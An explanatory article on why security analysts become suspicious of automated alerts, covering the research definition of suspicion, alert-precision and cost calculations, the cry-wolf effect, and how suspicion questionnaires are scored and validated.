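# Suspicion of automated security alerts: its causes, measurement and effects on performance

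## What suspicion of an automated alert is

A person is suspicious of an automated alert when they are unsure what it means, think someone may be using it to do harm, and are trying to work out what is really going on. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, treat suspicion as different from distrust. They have studied suspicion mainly since about 2008, and much of the work has come from the US Air Force and its contractors.

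Suppose an analyst is on night duty in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks and investigates alerts. An alert, an automated message that something may need attention, appears. It concerns the server that stores the company's security logs, which record who did what on the network. The server is sending data to an unfamiliar address, and the software recommends disconnecting it at once. Software of this kind is called a decision aid because it gives advice while the analyst makes the final decision.

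If the traffic turns out to be a new backup service that nobody announced, the alert was a false alarm. If an intruder had copied the logs and no alert had appeared, that would have been a miss. Compliance is acting when the aid gives an alert, in this case by taking the server off the network. Reliance is not acting when the aid gives no alert, which is how the analyst treats every other server that night.

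Most alerts get very little thought. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of software that sorts alerts, cites industry reports of high daily volumes, many false alarms and growing backlogs. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alerts, skimming for severe ones and relying on the tool's severity scores, which leaves gaps that a skilled attacker can exploit. An analyst who closes the log-server alert in two seconds because the last forty were false is not suspicious of it in the researchers' sense.

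This alert, though, bothers the analyst. Without the log server, the team would have no record of what happened next, which is what an intruder would want. The alert also lacks the field that normally identifies the detection rule behind it. The analyst wonders whether somebody has got into the alerting tool.

### Three components at once

State suspicion is a person's "simultaneous state of cognitive activity, uncertainty, and perceived malintent" about information that an outside agent electronically generates, collects, sends, analyses or uses. *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) introduced this definition, and later researchers have mostly adopted it. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), the final report of an Air Force research programme, quotes it.

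Uncertainty here means that the user has not yet decided whether to trust the technology and keeps collecting evidence. Perceived malintent is the belief that someone may be using the information or the system to do harm, though the user has not concluded that this is happening. Cognitive activity is the effort of thinking up and testing other explanations for what looks odd.

The definition needs every component. Without perceived malintent, the analyst is troubleshooting and would accept a botched software update as the explanation for the missing field. Strang (2020), in *Recognizing Potential Cyberspace Warriors through the Use of Suspicion Propensity Index*, gives the example of a person who is uncertain about some software because they lack training but is not suspicious of it. Without uncertainty, the analyst is already convinced that an intruder controls the tool and has nothing left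 to find out. Without cognitive activity, the analyst has a bad feeling but never follows it up.

The word "simultaneous" also excludes an analyst who puzzles over an alert at nine o'clock and worries about hackers in general at noon, because the doubt and the thought of harm have to concern the same information. In practice, the three components probably reinforce one another, since anyone who thinks an alert may be a trick has something to be unsure about and to think through.

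The idea of suspicion as suspended judgment predates its use in research on computers. Strang quotes Fein's 1996 definition from social psychology, in which a suspicious person "actively entertains multiple, plausibly rival hypotheses" about someone's motive or genuineness. Fein was describing suspicion of another person's behaviour. Bobko and colleagues applied the idea to information that reaches the user through a machine, where the person behind it may be unseen or may not exist.

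### Trust, distrust and plain uncertainty

Four analysts could respond to the log-server alert in different ways. One trusts the tool because it has been right for months, and disconnects the server. Another distrusts it because it has flagged every new backup service since the spring, and closes the alert unread. A third is new, has never seen an alert like this and doesn't know what it means, so asks a colleague. The fourth is suspicious, and leaves the server connected and the alert open while checking the traffic through a separate system that an intruder in the alerting tool could not have changed.

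A newcomer and a suspicious analyst may look alike to a supervisor, since both delay acting on an alert. But a page of the vendor's manual may be enough to reassure the newcomer, while the suspicious analyst may not accept an answer that comes from the vendor or passes through the same system as the alert.

Distrust is a settled negative expectation. It doesn't require a belief that anyone means harm, because a user can distrust a tool for performing badly. Calhoun and colleagues therefore predict that a consistently bad system should arouse little suspicion, because its users know what to expect, and that a system that works well only on some days should arouse more.

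The same researchers describe trust as the absence of uncertainty, which seems too strong. Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues (2020), in *Do you still trust me?*, start from a common definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party without monitoring it. An analyst can trust the source of an alert in this sense and still not know how a particular alert will turn out. A suspicious analyst, unlike a trusting one, has not decided whether to rely on the source.

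Bobko and colleagues also argue that trust inhibits suspicion and that distrust can help trigger it. If so, suspicion is more than a midpoint between the two. The evidence on this is thin. *The dynamic interplay of trustworthiness and state suspicion in teams over time* compared team members' ratings of trustworthiness and of their own suspicion across several sessions, and found that the two were separate but modestly related processes. Ratings of trustworthiness did not appear to affect later suspicion, which fits poorly with the idea that trust inhibits it. Initial suspicion did appear to affect the next ratings of trustworthiness, but the effect was only marginally statistically significant. The study concerned people working in teams, and the same pattern may not hold for alerts.

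### From a cue to a suspicious state

Bobko and colleagues set out the path into suspicion as a model with three stages, which Strang describes in some detail.

Suspicion begins with cues in the situation. One cue is missing information. Strang cites earlier research in which people who noticed gaps in a policy were more likely to suspect a hidden motive behind it. Another is a pattern of negative discrepancies, where the system repeatedly behaves worse than the user expected. Features of the interface, such as slow responses, can also be cues. The log-server alert has a missing field and an odd recommendation, and if the console has been slow since midnight, the analyst has cues of all three kinds.

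In the second stage, the person filters the cues, and the result depends on their past experience, willingness to rely on automation, general readiness to trust and spare mental capacity. An analyst who dealt with a tampered tool last year will interpret the missing field differently from one who has seen a string of careless updates. An analyst with sixty alerts waiting may attach no significance to it. Calhoun and colleagues predicted that a heavy mental load would keep suspicion low in nearly everyone, because suspicion uses the same limited mental resources as the rest of the work. Several experiments have since tested this and other parts of the model.

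The third stage covers the immediate consequences of suspicion. The suspicious person analyses what they have collected, tries to predict what would follow from each possible response, and looks for facts that would reduce the uncertainty. The analyst might ask what an intruder would do in the minute after the log server went offline. This is stressful and tiring, and Strang infers that people cannot keep it up for long because it would use up the resources that vigilance depends on.

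Strang's account is unclear about when suspicion begins. In one passage the cue itself triggers suspicion, and in another the person becomes suspicious only after interpreting the cue in light of their own traits. The second version is more consistent with the filter, because if the cue alone were enough, everyone who saw the missing field would become suspicious, whatever their traits.

The model also contains no quantities. It gives someone introducing an alerting tool a list of things to check, but no way to calculate how many missing fields are too many. Increasing a cue may not even increase suspicion. In one project that Calhoun and colleagues list, Barelka and others expected suspicion to follow an inverted U, rising and then falling as a discrepancy grew. They give no reason in the summary, but a plausible one is that users don't notice a small discrepancy, while a huge one leaves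 them no doubt, so they feel distrust instead of suspicion.

### The suspicious person and the paranoid one

State suspicion is temporary, whereas suspicion propensity is a person's lasting tendency to enter that state. Propensity is part of the filter in the second stage. In work included in the report by Calhoun and colleagues, Odle-Dusseau and Bobko define it using the same components as state suspicion. People with a high propensity readily see possible malintent in information they receive, feel unsure what it means and start looking for explanations. They can still spend a whole shift without suspecting anything, and strong enough cues can make even a very trusting person suspicious.

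Odle-Dusseau and Bobko distinguished this tendency from paranoia, which they defined, following earlier literature, as exaggerated and irrational distrust. In their account, a paranoid person feels no uncertainty, having already decided that someone intends harm. In one scenario they wrote for a questionnaire, your computer starts running slower than usual during a search. A trusting person assumes it is probably nothing and carries on. A suspicious person worries that a hacker may be trying to get in, but also tries to think of other reasons. A paranoid person is certain that something is very wrong and shuts the machine down before the search finishes.

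The scenario works for a home computer but is less clear in a security operations centre, where disconnecting a machine before investigating may be a sensible precaution. An observer could not tell a paranoid analyst from a careful one by the disconnection alone, and would have to know whether the analyst was still open to another explanation.

Confusing the state of suspicion with the tendency to be suspicious leads to mistakes in reading the research. Strang gave the propensity questionnaire to 57 people from the Air Force's cyber career field and 65 from other fields, and the cyber group scored higher. Alarcon and Capiola (2025), in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, later cited this as a finding that suspicion is high in cyberspace operations. But the questionnaire's items are about everyday situations, such as friends who met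 up without inviting you. The scores suggest that the cyber group is more inclined to be suspicious in general, but they do not measure how often its members are suspicious at work.

### Whom the user suspects

To be suspicious, the user must imagine that someone is doing the harm. Calhoun and colleagues mention the technology's developer, the organisation that uses it, and a hacker. In the example, the vendor might exaggerate threats to sell a more expensive product, the employer might have set up the tool to watch its own staff, or an intruder might have altered the tool so that the team would cut off its own logs.

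An attacker can also mislead an aid without breaking into it. Alarcon and Capiola describe researchers who added black and white bars to a stop sign, which made an image classifier label it as a 35-mph speed limit sign. On a network, the equivalent would be traffic that an attacker has shaped to set off or avoid an alert. The analyst would then be right to suspect the alert even though the tool was working as designed.

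*Trust in AI* (2024), a review of research, reports that distrust of the parties who develop and use an AI system carries over to the system itself. Distrust of government sometimes carries over too, even when the application is private. Some researchers have therefore proposed that trust builds in layers, with users coming to trust first the government that regulates developers, then the companies, and then a particular recommendation. These findings concern distrust rather than suspicion, but if distrust can set off suspicion, an analyst who already thinks badly of the vendor should need less of a cue to become suspicious of an alert.

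The AI model that produced the alert is a harder case. Bobko and colleagues wrote of an "external agent", while Alarcon and Capiola attribute the malintent to the machine in their paraphrase of the definition. To be suspicious, the user only has to think that the model might have intentions, whether or not it can have any. Gibson and colleagues designed a game in which a partner, either a person or a robot, twice returned less money than promised. To give the robot a believable reason for keeping the money, they told participants in advance that it behaved in a self-preserving way. Without that explanation, many participants would probably have attributed the short payment to a malfunction.

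The usefulness of a check depends partly on whom the analyst suspects. A second tool from the same vendor can help expose an intruder who has altered the first one, but it is of little use if the analyst suspects the vendor.

### Where the idea came from

Students at the Air Force Institute of Technology had studied the subject for several years before the 2014 definition. In *Suspicion Modeling in Support of Cyber-Influence Operations/Tactics*, Paguirigan (2008) asked a focus group of military IT professionals what shapes users' suspicion of technology. Their themes included credibility, complexity, personal consequences, the technology's security and what other people had told them. Paguirigan's reasoning resembles the later model in that a violated expectation may arouse suspicion, and the user then reassesses the technology and decides whether to trust it.

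A year later Olson (2009), in *The Development of IT Suspicion as a Construct and Subsequent Measure*, wrote a definition and a questionnaire and tested them in a pilot study, using a laptop exercise intended to make people suspicious. The answers suggested that suspicion has independent state and trait parts. Olson also argued that an employee with no suspicion leaves the network open to attack, and that one with too much communicates badly and gets less done.

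Alex Barelka chaired Olson's thesis committee and later co-wrote the 2014 definition. In between, Barelka co-wrote *Trustworthiness and IT Suspicion* (Lyons, Stokes and colleagues, 2011), a *Human Factors* article on how IT suspicion relates to neighbouring concepts. The 2014 definition also drew on research from communication, management, marketing and neurology, but a fairly small group of people developed it, and many of them also worked on the studies that use it.

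### Suspicion among other attitudes to AI

Alarcon and Capiola, of the Air Force Research Laboratory, approach suspicion from the study of trust in AI. In their model, a user notices cues from the system and forms a view of how well it performs, what it is for and how it works. This view leads to an attitude, which influences whether the user complies with the system or relies on it. Alarcon and Capiola classify these attitudes by whether the user feels positive or negative about the system and by how much mental effort the user spends judging it.

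| Mental effort | Positive feeling | Negative feeling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Curiosity | Suspicion |
| Moderate | Trust | Distrust |
| Low | Complacency | Under-reliance |

This arrangement better suits the everyday work of a security operations centre. An analyst who accepts the tool's severity scores without looking is complacent, and one who dismisses its alerts as noise without looking is under-relying on it. In the three-stage model, both simply failed to become suspicious. Alarcon and Capiola can also explain why an odd alert makes one person curious and another suspicious. They suggest that curiosity is more likely when little is at risk or when what the user finds out is not negative. The analyst with the log server might well have been curious about the same alert in a training exercise.

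The 2014 definition separates a suspected attack from a suspected fault better than Alarcon and Capiola's two scales do. An irritated analyst might spend an hour trying to find out why the tool keeps dropping a field. The effort is high and the feeling is negative, which by Alarcon and Capiola's proposition "will result in suspicion", yet the analyst may think the cause is only sloppy programming. Alarcon and Capiola include malintent and uncertainty in their written definition, and they describe suspicion as withholding an evaluation, but neither scale measures malintent or uncertainty. This omission matters to a security team because a suspected fault calls for a message to the vendor, while a suspected intruder may call for an investigation that the vendor's tool cannot monitor.

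There is little evidence from AI systems for either scheme. Alarcon and Capiola offer theirs as propositions for others to test, and they note how little research exists on suspicion of AI. They also consider whether the attitude fits the machine, which the 2014 definition leaves out. Following earlier researchers, they call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and they count distrust of a poor system as calibrated too. By the same standard, whether the analyst was right to hold off disconnecting the log server depends on how often the tool's alerts are true and how likely it is that someone has tampered with the tool.

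## How much doubt an alert deserves

Even a tool that nobody has tampered with sends false alarms. A team can calculate the alert precision, which is the share of alerts that are true, from three quantities. The base rate is the share of all events that are real threats, the detection rate is the share of real threats that set off an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that set one off. The team needs to know the alert precision to tell whether its analysts doubt the alerts too much or too little.

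### Calculating alert precision

Suppose a company's network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector flags 90% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious events | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless events | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All events | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

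Of roughly 1,090 alerts, 90 (about 8%) are true, so an analyst who assumes that any given alert is false will be right about 92% of the time.

The general formula is an application of Bayes' theorem. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

alert precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all events that produce true alerts, and the denominator adds the share that produce false ones. For the company, this gives 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.0009999), or about 0.083.

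Many people are surprised that an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when intrusions are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If only one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be true, a detector that caught every intrusion could flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000.

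The false alarm rate matters so much because most activity is harmless. Detecting every attack would raise the company's alert precision only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate by 90% would raise it to 47%.

An alert with an 8% chance of being true is still informative, because it raises the chance that the event is malicious from one in 10,000 to about one in twelve. If an event sets off no alert, the chance is about one in 100,000, so analysts can usually assume it is not malicious.

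The term "false alarm rate" has two meanings, so a vendor may quote a low rate for a tool while an analyst complains of a high one. Axelsson divides the number of false alarms by the number of harmless events, which gives 0.1% for the company's detector. Other researchers divide it by the number of alerts, which gives 92%.

People also disagree about what makes an alert false. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, discuss alerts that a company's own scheduled security scan triggers because it resembles an intrusion. Some researchers don't count these as false positives. A team that follows this definition will report higher precision than one that counts only real threats as true positives.

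A team can estimate precision from the alerts it has already investigated. Those alerts don't include the threats the detector missed, so to estimate the detection rate, the team has to test the detector with known attacks and count how many it flags. The 8% is an average across detection rules. One rule may be right half the time and another once in a thousand alerts, so the team should calculate precision separately for each rule that has enough past alerts.

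### Low base rates in practice

Precision in real security work is often about this low. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites older work in which typically more than 90% of intrusion alarms, and often as many as 99%, were false. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts in security operations centres rose 685% from February to June 2026, and that only 5.8% of them were genuine risks.

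Security teams face a similar problem with notices of newly discovered software flaws, because they have to decide which ones need attention. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws for 2026 by 13 November. Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, a share that has stayed stable, and they seem to exploit those found with AI about as often. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 14 confirmed cases among 1,061 AI-assisted discoveries, or 1.3%.

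An increase in notices is therefore not a reason to doubt each one more. If the total doubles and the exploited share stays the same, the number of real threats doubles too. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google figures consistent with this, with exploitations up by almost 100%.

The 1.4% is a rough base rate. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws and their exploitation, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which inflates the published total. A company's systems may also not contain a flaw that attackers exploit elsewhere. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) advises security teams to consider their own exposure and the likely business impact as well as exploitation data.

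### When a doubtful alert is worth checking

Whether to check an alert depends on precision and on the costs of a wasted check and a missed threat, which are very different. Let p be the probability that the alert is true, C the cost of checking it and L the loss from a missed threat. Checking costs C whether the alert is true or false. Leaving the alert alone costs nothing if it is false and L if it is true, an average of p × L. Checking therefore has the lower expected cost when C is less than p × L, or when p is greater than C/L.

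Closing an alert unread can be a mistake even when the alert is probably false. If a check takes $15 worth of an analyst's time and a missed threat costs $5,000, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real threat is above 0.3%. For the company's alerts, that chance is 8%, and ignoring one costs about $413 on average. Checking every alert costs about $16,000 a day, while ignoring them all would cost $450,000.

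The same rule applies to stronger responses, which have higher thresholds. If disconnecting the log server would prevent the $5,000 loss but cost $1,000 in lost records and disrupted work, the threshold for disconnecting it is 20%. An alert with an 8% chance of being true is below that threshold, so the analyst should check first, as the suspicious analyst did. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma over users whom a detector flags as hackers. Acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

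The rule assumes that a check always reveals the truth and that finding a threat prevents the whole loss. Moosmann and colleagues showed 12 full-time analysts real alarms from their own security operations centre, and 83% of the analysts' decisions were correct. That figure covers both true and false alarms, so the share of threats caught may differ. If a check caught 83% of threats, the threshold would rise only to 0.36%.

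Lack of time is a bigger problem. If $15 pays for fifteen minutes, checking 1,090 alerts takes more than 270 hours, or 34 eight-hour shifts. In a small team, checking one alert leaves less time for others, so the real cost of a check may be well above $15. Such a team has to leave some alerts above the threshold unchecked, and it should first check the alerts where a few minutes' work prevents the largest expected loss.

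### The cry wolf effect

People who have received many false alarms tend to respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them, even when those alarms are true. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect, after Aesop's fable.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004), a paper on weather warnings, uses the fable to derive the cost rule. It prices the villagers' response at $60, for six people losing an hour's work, and the loss of three sheep at $600, which puts the threshold at a 10% chance of a wolf. By this reckoning, the boy should have called even when he thought there was a 90% chance that no wolf was there, and the villagers gave up too soon.

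Someone who sets up a warning system may have to allow for users who comply less often as false alarms become more common. Roulston and Smith modelled such users and found that it can be better to warn them less often than the cost rule suggests. In one simple version of the model, where precautions cost very little, the best policy was to warn only when the probability exceeded about 58%. But raising the threshold cut expected costs by less than 5% when confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms, which is probably closer to the situation in network security. Roulston and Smith assumed the relationship between false alarms and compliance instead of measuring it.

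In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) report four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, who ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system monitored production for faulty products. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. Only the base rate of faults differed between groups, and the detector was equally good in all of them. Participants learned how precise the alarms were from practice and then from a table of the actual figures.

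When participants could not check an alarm, those whose alarms were true 10% of the time eventually responded to only about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time responded to nearly all. In the second experiment, participants could look at the underlying data, which took about eight seconds. The cry wolf effect almost disappeared, and even the 10% group checked most alarms. Nearly doubling the time needed for a check made little difference. Giving participants another task to do at the same time had a larger effect, and the 10% group again ignored most alarms.

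These experiments recorded people's behavior but did not measure their trust or suspicion. They suggest that the cry wolf effect depends heavily on whether people have the means and time to check alerts. If that holds outside the laboratory, analysts with a long queue of alerts are especially prone to the effect.

### Matching responses to precision

Many people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, which psychologists call probability matching. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time while they worked on other tasks. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms, and about 10% took an all-or-none approach. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites later studies in which people who were told what share of alarms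 were true also responded at about that rate.

Group averages can make matching look more common than it is. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, average response rates closely followed precision in the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true. But of the 35 participants in those groups, 16 ignored nearly all the alarms, 16 responded to some and 3 responded to nearly all.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy when the user can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a user who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while one who responds to a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time.

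The cost rule treats alerts with the same probability and costs alike, so an analyst with enough time should check all of them or none. If analysts at the company checked only 8% of alerts because only 8% are true, they would check about 90 a day and find about seven of that day's 90 threats. The missed threats would cost more than $400,000 a day, compared with about $16,000 for checking every alert. A manager who tells analysts that only 8% of alerts are true should therefore also tell them the cost rule's threshold for checking.

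Ignoring the less precise alarms made sense in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Participants gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for any mistake, so responding was the better choice only when an alarm was more than 50% likely to be true. When they could check alarms, however, participants acted as if a miss were worse than a false alarm. Those whose alarms were 90% precise often accepted a 10% risk of responding to a false alarm, but those whose alarms were 10% precise rarely accepted the same risk of missing a fault. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story may have made misses seem more serious. If so, people consider the consequences of errors to some extent, even when their response rates follow precision.

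### When an attacker has altered the aid

The calculations so far assume that a detector makes mistakes at a fairly steady rate and that nobody chooses which mistakes it makes. An attacker who can alter the detector changes these probabilities. If an intruder suppresses every alert about their own activity, the detection rate for that activity falls from 90% to zero, and a lack of alerts no longer provides any reassurance about it.

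An intruder could also exploit the cost rule by generating false alerts. Adding 30,000 a day would push the company's alert precision just below 0.3%, and a team that followed the rule mechanically would stop checking. The team would notice a sudden increase of that size but might miss a slow one. Axelsson expected attacks on detectors to become more common as more organisations installed detectors, and noted that if a detector learns what normal behaviour looks like, an attacker can gradually train it to accept malicious activity as normal.

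Tampering also changes the costs. Disconnecting the log server because of an accidental false alarm wastes $1,000. If an intruder forged the alert, disconnecting the server could lead to the loss the analyst was trying to prevent.

In principle, the analyst can include the chance of tampering in the calculation. If t is the probability that an intruder controls the tool, the probability that an alert is true is (1 − t) × 8% + t × s, where s is the share of alerts that would be true under the intruder's control. The analyst can estimate the 8% from past alerts, but they are a poor guide to t and s because an intruder can change tactics at any time. A record of the tool's normal precision and alert volume still helps, since a sudden change in either is a reason to inspect the tool from a separate system.

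## How to measure suspicion

Researchers mostly measure suspicion with questionnaires, because an observer can see an analyst hesitate over an alert but can't tell why. One questionnaire measures how suspicious a person is after a particular event (state suspicion), and another measures their general tendency to be suspicious (suspicion propensity). Many studies of automated tools use a trust questionnaire instead, and some also record behaviour or brain activity.

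### The state suspicion scale

The main questionnaire for state suspicion has 20 items and first appeared in *The Construct of Suspicion and How It Can Benefit Theories and Models* (Bobko et al., 2014). Calhoun and colleagues reprint it and describe its development. Bobko and Odle-Dusseau collected items that earlier researchers had used, and interviewed five undergraduates about times when something on a computer had made them suspicious. They tried the first version on 52 bank employees. They revised it after a workshop and after doctoral students tried to match each item to the component it was meant to measure.

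Respondents rate each of the 20 statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Six statements concern malintent, five uncertainty, four cognitive activity and five suspicion in general. For the eight statements where agreement indicates a lack of suspicion, the scorer reverses the answer by subtracting it from 6.

Suppose the analyst who held off disconnecting the log server fills in the scale afterwards.

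| Component | Items (reversed) | Example | Scores after reversing | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malintent | 6 (4) | "I felt like I was being taken advantage of." | 4, 4, 3, 5, 3, 4 | 3.83 |
| Uncertainty | 5 (2) | "Nothing seemed unusual about the process." (reversed) | 4, 5, 4, 5, 5 | 4.60 |
| Cognitive activity | 4 (0) | "I kept thinking that some behaviors were unusual." | 5, 4, 5, 4 | 4.50 |
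| Overall suspicion | 5 (2) | "I was suspicious of things during the event." | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.20 |

The analyst strongly disagreed that nothing seemed unusual, so that answer changes from 1 to 5. The 20 scores add up to 85, an average of 4.25. If the scorer forgot to reverse the eight items, the same answers would average 3.25, which is close to neutral.

The wording is general so that researchers can adapt it. In an experiment where students planned convoy routes with advice from a simulated automated system, the items named that system, including one about whether students felt they were "intentionally being misled" by it. Some items need further rewording to suit a security alert. One is about being asked for unnecessary information, which makes sense for an online form but not for a warning about a log server. Another is about whether "the people I was dealing with" were truthful,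 but an analyst may not think of an alert as coming from people.

Several items also fit their component loosely. An analyst who lacks confidence in "the integrity of the whole process" scores higher on malintent, but may think the vendor is careless. The item about truthful people counts towards uncertainty, though it seems closer to malintent. A team that needs to distinguish a suspected attack from a suspected fault should add a more direct item, such as "Someone may have altered this alert to mislead me."

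### Reliability and fit

The most detailed figures in the report by Calhoun and colleagues come from the convoy experiment, which involved 261 undergraduates and used a seven-point version of the scale. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to a set of items go together. It normally runs from 0 to 1, and many researchers regard .70 as acceptable. Alpha was .92 for the whole scale, .84 for malintent, .83 for overall suspicion, .76 for uncertainty and .65 for cognitive activity.

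The .92 is less impressive than it looks, because alpha rises with the number of items. If k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them, then roughly:

alpha = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For a 20-item scale with an alpha of .92, the average correlation between items is about .37. Four items that correlated this well would have an alpha of only about .70, so the cognitive activity items are a little worse than the rest of the scale, and there are too few of them. Reaching .80 would take about nine cognitive activity items of the same quality.

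Researchers often shorten the scale, and versions in the Air Force programme had as few as two or three items. By the same formula, three typical items would have an alpha of about .63. A three-item version can also have only one item per component, so researchers cannot tell whether a low score for malintent reflects a real difference or the wording of that item.

A high alpha doesn't prove that the items measure suspicion, since answers about annoyance would also correlate with each other. The researchers therefore used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the answers formed the groups that the theory predicts. A model with four related factors, one for each row of the table above, fitted better than two models built around a single factor. This is some evidence that the components are distinct, although their scores were strongly correlated (.57 to .78).

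The four-factor model still fitted only marginally. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was .85, and common rules of thumb call for at least .90 or .95. Its root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) was .09, and the usual upper limit is .06 or .08. The reversed items may be part of the problem. People often answer positively and negatively worded items differently, whatever the items are about. Four of the six malintent items are reversed and none of the cognitive activity items are, so some of the apparent difference between those two components could come from the wording.

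Scores on the scale were also related to other measures in ways that make sense. Students who were generally suspicious of what others told them scored higher, as did students with higher general mental ability. The negative correlation with propensity to trust was fairly small, as one would expect if the scale measures a reaction to events more than a lasting trait.

### What the average hides

Researchers commonly average all 20 items into one suspicion score, but this conflicts with the definition of suspicion, which requires uncertainty, cognitive activity and perceived malintent at once. Suppose one user scores 5 for uncertainty, 5 for cognitive activity and 1 for malintent, while another scores 3.67 for each. Both average 3.67. The first user is confused by the alert and trying hard to explain it, but doesn't think anyone means harm, and so is not suspicious by the definition. The second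 may be mildly suspicious.

Averaging the 15 items that measure the components, instead of the three component scores, does not solve the problem. The first user's average falls to 3.40 because malintent has the most items, but a user who scores 5 for malintent and uncertainty and 1 for cognitive activity would average 3.93. That user is not suspicious by the definition either, yet scores higher than the mildly suspicious user.

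A team could instead require a minimum score on every component, for example by counting a user as suspicious only if all three scores are above 3, the neutral point. The baffled user then fails because of the 1 for malintent, while the mildly suspicious user and the analyst with the log server pass. This rule doesn't use the five items on overall suspicion, so the team can use them as a check. If many people pass but deny being suspicious, the reworded items are probably flawed.

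The minimum rule is more vulnerable to measurement error than an average because one score that is low by chance is enough to fail someone. The typical error in a component score is its standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − alpha). With a standard deviation of 0.8 for each component and the alphas from the convoy experiment, the typical error is about 0.47 for cognitive activity, 0.39 for uncertainty and 0.32 for malintent. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a user whose true level is 3.5 on every component would fail the rule about 28% of the time, while the average of their three scores would fall below 3 less than 2% of the time.

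Averages are therefore better for comparing groups, as long as the team also reports each component separately. A minimum rule is better for deciding whether one person was suspicious, but it needs more items on cognitive activity than the current scale has. The cut-off of 3 is only a starting point. To choose a better one, a team could run an exercise in which some analysts find evidence of tampering and others find evidence of a software bug, then check which cut-off best separates the two groups.

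### When to ask

An analyst may be suspicious of an alert for only ten minutes, so a questionnaire at the end of the shift depends on memory. Calhoun and colleagues summarise an experiment by Khazon that followed suspicion over time in 370 participants. In preliminary results, suspicion rose, levelled off and then declined. When researchers ask could therefore affect what they conclude about a tool. A good time to ask is just after the analyst has decided what to do, before anyone reveals whether the alert was true. Once analysts know that an alert was forged, they may remember being more suspicious than they were.

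Asking analysts about their suspicion several times would show how it changes, but the questions may themselves make analysts suspicious. An analyst who took a missing field for a glitch may reconsider when asked on a form whether someone was trying to mislead them. By the third form, the analyst may be looking for a trick in every alert.

The researchers who ran the convoy experiment were concerned about this, so they asked each student only once, at a randomly assigned point: after the first, third or last of six scored trials. Comparing the three groups can show how suspicion changes without anyone answering twice. But only about 87 of the 261 students answered at each point, and differences between people make changes over time harder to see.

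*The dynamic interplay of trustworthiness and state suspicion in teams over time* measured suspicion three times in 195 people who worked in 39 teams. This allowed the researchers to relate each person's earlier answers to their later ones. But if suspicion rises between the first and second measurements in a study like this, the first questionnaire may be part of the reason.

Bowling and others tried a compromise in a trivia experiment, also part of the Air Force programme, with more than 400 students. The students answered two short questions after each trivia item and completed a longer suspicion scale at the end. The short questions were about whether their partner had given them "good" or "bad" automation, so they reminded the students in every round that the partner might be working against them.

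A team can estimate how much asking analysts about suspicion changes it by questioning one group after every alert and another only after the last one. If the first group's final suspicion scores are higher, the questions probably raised suspicion. A security operations centre with a dozen analysts is too small for this comparison to be precise. It could instead ask each analyst about a few randomly chosen alerts and mix the questions about suspicion with others on workload and clarity.

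### The tendency to be suspicious

Strang used the Suspicion Propensity Index to compare cyber personnel with people in other fields. The index contains 11 everyday scenarios, each followed by four possible responses. Participants rate how accurately each response describes them, on a five-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate".

In one scenario, you buy a book from an unfamiliar discount website, and no confirmation email arrives. The trusting response is to wait a few days. The paranoid response is to be certain that the money is gone and do something drastic, such as cancelling your credit card. The other two responses indicate suspicion. Emailing the company and looking for more information about it combines uncertainty with cognitive activity, while wondering whether it was dangerous to give your card details combines uncertainty with perceived malintent.

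No single response covers all three components, so a total score has the same weakness as an average on the state scale. Someone who always wonders about bad motives but never looks for another explanation could get the same total as someone who does a bit of both.

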